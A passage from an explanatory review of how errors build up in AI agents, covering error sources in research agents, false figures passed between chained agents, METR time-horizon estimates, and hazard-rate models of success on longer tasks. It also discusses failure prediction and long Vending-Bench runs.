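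In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the source errors fell in the first third of the run. Salesforce's open-source system had fewer early source errors, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last third. When the researchers replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 on 20 questions, the share of errors in the last third hardly changed (43.4% and 42.7%). The pattern may therefore come more from how the system organizes its work than from the model.

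The method infers links between claims without showing that one claim caused another, and Zhan and colleagues call these links potential dependencies. Suppose an agent writes, without a source, that a company has offices in Paris and Rome, and later writes that it has an office in Rome. The method links the two claims because the second follows from the first. But the model may have drawn both from the same faulty memory, and might have made the second claim without the first. To find out, researchers would have to remove the first claim and rerun the agent from that point.

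The 57% figure is also close to what chance would produce, because a source has to come before the error it leads to. If two errors fall at random points in a run, the earlier one falls in the first third 56% of the time. With three errors, the chance that the first falls there rises to 70%. The early sources in the Gemini and OpenAI systems are therefore weak evidence that early claims are especially dangerous. Salesforce's late errors are harder to explain by chance.

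The findings on search suggest one way a false belief could persist. Agents used much less of the material they retrieved late in a run, even when it was more relevant. They also ignored small groups of passages more often than large ones of similar relevance. If only one page contradicts an early mistake, and the agent finds it late, the agent may well not use it. However, Zhan and colleagues measured unused material in general and didn't test whether it contradicted anything.

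An agent can also pick up a false belief from the question. The benchmark includes 25 unanswerable questions, each made by changing a detail in a solvable one. Gemini's agent recognized none of them as unanswerable in two attempts at each, while OpenAI's recognized 28%. The other 75 questions had caused the most hallucinations in two other agents, so none of these error rates apply to ordinary use.

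### From one agent to another

When one agent passes its work to another, the second agent may receive a false claim without the evidence behind it. In the four-agent financial analysis from *The Hallucination Snowball*, only the first agent could read the company filings, so the final agent could check the text only for internal consistency. The researchers planted the 346 false figures after the first agent had finished, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. For example, they changed Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion.

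Two outside checkers then examined the text at every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference data. At least one of them detected 244 of the errors (70.5%) at every stage. Both checkers missed 82 of the errors (23.7%) in the final text. Detection fell mostly when the second agent turned figures into calculations and the third turned calculations into prose.

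Some of the undetected errors may no longer have been in the text. In a second experiment using Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, the researchers measured how many false figures remained in the final report.

| When a program checked the figures | False figures in the final report |
|---|---|
| Never | 60.7% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% |
| After every agent | 16.2% |

Nearly 40% of the false figures disappeared without any checking, possibly because the agents left them out or replaced them.

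The experiment mainly shows that a correction has to reach an agent that can still use it. The paper interprets the table as showing that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but the check after the last agent could only report errors, because no agent was left to correct them. The checking program also had the reference figures, which a real company might not have in a convenient form.

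Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors became less common along a chain of models. Two or three models in sequence answered questions about ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all the previous answers. In the chains of three, a hallucination score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

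Much of this fall probably comes from the order of the models. The paper's average scores for each model match those for each position, which means GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. GPT-5.3 scored highest and Llama lowest, so the score might have fallen even if no model had read the others' answers.

A separate test that varied the answering order gives a better comparison. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last, which suggests that seeing earlier answers helped, but by about 0.09 rather than 0.15.

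The researchers also tracked individual claims from each answer to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The error stayed the same | 21.3% |
| The error got worse | 7.3% |
| The next model deleted it | 11.4% |
| It was right, but the next model distorted or removed it | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

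So corrections were far more common than errors that got worse. The two studies differ mainly in what the later agents could know. A model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from memory, but an agent that sees only the previous agent's text has little chance of working out Boeing's true costs.

Repeated rewriting can also damage correct claims. In the chains of three, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, which Jamshidi and colleagues attribute partly to models removing or distorting valid details. The order of the models matters here too. GPT-5.3's accuracy was 0.792 when it answered first and 0.789 or 0.791 when it answered last, so rewriting itself seems to have lowered accuracy very little.

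Even a small loss of accuracy per edit could matter in a document that agents edit many times. If each edit damaged 0.5% of the correct claims and no later edit restored them, 90% would survive 20 edits and 61% would survive 100. Jamshidi and colleagues planned chains of five and seven models but report results only for two and three, which is too few to measure a loss of this size. If later editors can consult the original sources, they can restore some damaged claims, and accuracy would level off instead of continuing to fall.

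## Success rates on longer tasks

AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Several researchers have used this decline to estimate how the risk of failure changes during a task, which could show whether errors accumulate. Most of them rely on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In this section, a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, and the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of that time, given no failure so far. A step is one turn by the agent or, in an arithmetic experiment, one calculated value.

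### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then attempts each task several times, each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and METR fits the curve

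success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, the agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long an agent can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

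The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR later fixed a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
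| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models did worse when the work required judgment. When asked to design new tests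 for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

### Why the longest estimates are uncertain

Before the November update, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this collection.

METR (2026) examined the main sources of error in March. About 80% of individual human timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated length most for the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR considers the correction very uncertain.

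The horizon also depends on results for tasks much shorter than the horizon itself. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% for longer. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve, which nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours.

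### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. He assumed that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves with each additional horizon:

success rate = 2^(−t / h)

This is the formula (1 − e)ⁿ with minutes in place of tokens. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If the agent needs to succeed 99% of the time, its tasks can be at most about 1/70 as long as its 50% horizon. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, as they had since 2019, the 99% horizon would reach the current 50% horizon in about four years.

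Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one fewer parameter. The curve implies an 80% horizon 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured figure was 25% (an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes), which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. However, a nearly constant hazard can also occur when agents recover well. In the earlier chain with recovery and permanent failure, runs recover from five out of six mistakes, yet the hazard still settles at a constant level.

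### A risk that seems to fall

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

success rate = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original curve. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as the risk of death does in old age. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, and at k = 0.6 it drops by about 24% each time t doubles. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for people.

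The table compares the curves for a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | Success at 8 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 84% | 6% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 82% | 9% | 1.1% | 33 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 66% | 31% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 1 | 80% | 20% | 11% | 36 seconds |

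A lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower rate on shorter ones, so it isn't better or worse in itself.

Ord describes the models in Hamilton's results as clustered around k = 0.6, while Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for the leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. The difference matters most for tasks that require high reliability, since the 99% horizon is about ten times as long at k = 0.9 as at k = 0.6.

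The data are not enough to show which curve is right at the extremes. Ord reports that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, although he finds the Weibull more plausible in advance. He estimates that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic curve. In METR's tests on tasks left out of the fitting, the Weibull and the ordinary logistic curve predicted results about equally well. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

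### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A group of tasks can show a falling hazard even if no individual task does, so a falling hazard doesn't prove self-correction. Self-correction could still contribute, since an agent that fixes its mistakes might become less likely to fail as it goes on. People might have a lower k because they are better at fixing their mistakes.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its hazard is constant within each kind, with a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones. The last column of the table gives the chance that the agent fails in the next 15 minutes if it hasn't failed yet.

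| Length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Chance of failing next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 20% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 4.5% |
| 4 hours | 50% | Practically 0 | 25% | 4.2% |

The overall hazard falls because most attempts at hard tasks fail early, which leaves mainly attempts at easy ones, and not because the agent improves during a task. A Weibull curve through the 15-minute and four-hour figures would have a k of about 0.53, although k is 1 for each individual task.

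METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of completing each of these tasks, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

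Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. The same is true of METR's logistic curve if β is 1 or less. Tasks with rising hazards can also produce these curves if they vary enough in difficulty. In Zhao's model, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that k within each task is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

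Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. But all the models attempted tasks from the same collection, so the same mixture of difficulties could have lowered k for all of them. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that the human curve might have a similar problem, because it combines people of different ability. This variation comes on top of the variation in tasks, which is all that a model's curve combines, so it could explain at least part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6, even if people are no better at correcting themselves.

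Self-correction doesn't necessarily make the hazard fall, either. In the chain with recovery and permanent failure, the hazard starts at zero, because a run has to go wrong before it can fail permanently. It then rises for a few steps and levels off. The recovery rates measured directly in agents' runs are much better evidence of self-correction than k is.

### Human minutes and agent steps

Plots of success against human time are also hard to interpret because the time a person needs is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, converted between the two using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier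 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On a plot against human time, the risk of failure would appear unusually low between 2 and 30 minutes, regardless of what happened during the runs.

Counting the agent's own steps doesn't solve the problem, because mistakes change the number of steps. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Whether failed runs are longer can also depend on which runs are compared. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 9,374 runs by programming agents. It found that failed runs were longer than successful runs by the same agent, but the pattern often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task.

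### Attempting the same task twice

Repeated attempts can help separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in risk during a task. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the chance that both succeed should equal the success rate at two hours. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both attempts succeed 71% of the time on easy tasks and 0.4% of the time on hard ones. The average is 36%, the same as the overall success rate at two hours.

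The matching length is less than two hours if the hazard rises during a task and more than two hours if it falls. Zhao used this to reanalyze METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any version of the main analysis. For the median model on the newer set of tasks, the matching length was about 1.6 hours, which corresponds to a k of about 1.5. For nine of the ten most capable models, the confidence interval was entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard.

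That result depends on which tasks are included. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length and that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested the second of these assumptions on chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model had to multiply the current value by the next number in one list and add the next number from another. Every 48-step problem began with the same steps as a 24-step problem. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts (87%) when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to 48.

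The first steps were harder because they were part of a longer task. In a follow-up experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and problems of 48 and 96 steps, the difference was 31.5 percentage points, about half of it due to longer lists.

If real tasks work this way, agents may do worse on long tasks because the work is harder from the start, rather than because the risk rises along the way. Zhao proves that these explanations generally can't be distinguished using only records of whether an agent completed each task. To tell them apart, benchmarks would also have to record whether the agent was still on track at a fixed checkpoint, in tasks with comparable beginnings.

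Zhao's records of individual steps show a rising hazard within runs. In the first experiment, the share of 48-step attempts with every step right was about 50 percentage points lower than the first 24 steps would predict if the hazard were constant. Earlier wrong values can't explain this, because the measure counts only the first wrong value in each attempt. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a separate problem, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short problem. Splitting the problem shortened the lists and removed the model's reasoning about the first half, so either change could have lowered the error rate.

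The experiment tested two small models on arithmetic problems without tools, but its results are consistent with those from the running-total task, where some models also became more likely to make a first mistake as the task went on.

### Telling a failing run from a hard task

Programs that monitor agents and predict failure have the same problem as the fitted curves. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate seems to perform well when all 20 runs are pooled, but it can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail.

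Each predictor's score is how often it gave a failed run a higher risk than a successful one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% is no better than chance. The table covers about 80,000 programming runs by three Llama 3 models.

| Information available | Comparing all runs | Comparing runs of the same model on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the model on the task | 94.5% | 50.0% |
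| First 2 turns of the run | 64.4% | 51.7% |
| First 5 turns | 68.6% | 54.3% |
| First 10 turns | 72.2% | 59.9% |
| First 20 turns | 74.6% | 65.3% |

For a given model and task, the early part of a run is a weak predictor of whether it will fail. Later turns are better predictors for these models, although the figures for those turns exclude runs that had already ended. In 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the scores for runs of the same task stayed at about 50% even after 20 turns.

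The predictors used features such as error messages, repetition and message length. If visible early errors greatly increased the chance of failure, they should have scored higher. The low scores don't rule out damage from less visible mistakes. An agent that builds a website in the wrong folder, as in the previous section, can produce a record that looks much like the record of a successful run.

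### Very long runs

Researchers can avoid comparing different tasks by following one long run of a single task. In Vending-Bench (2025), an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang and colleagues, every model tested had runs that went off course after the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

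These breakdowns didn't coincide with when the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) filled up, so running out of room doesn't explain them well. The kinds of mistakes are consistent with agents acting on false beliefs. For example, an agent that expects a delivery too early may plan its sales around products it doesn't have.

Even a small constant risk of breakdown would end many runs of this length, so the breakdowns alone don't show that the risk rises over time. To test whether it does, researchers would need to run the same model many times and record when each run broke down. If 20% of runs broke down in the first 50 simulated days and the risk stayed constant, 20% of the remaining runs would break down in the next 50, bringing the total to 36%. A much higher total would suggest that the risk rises during a run, while a lower one could mean that agents become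 more reliable or that some runs were safer from the start.
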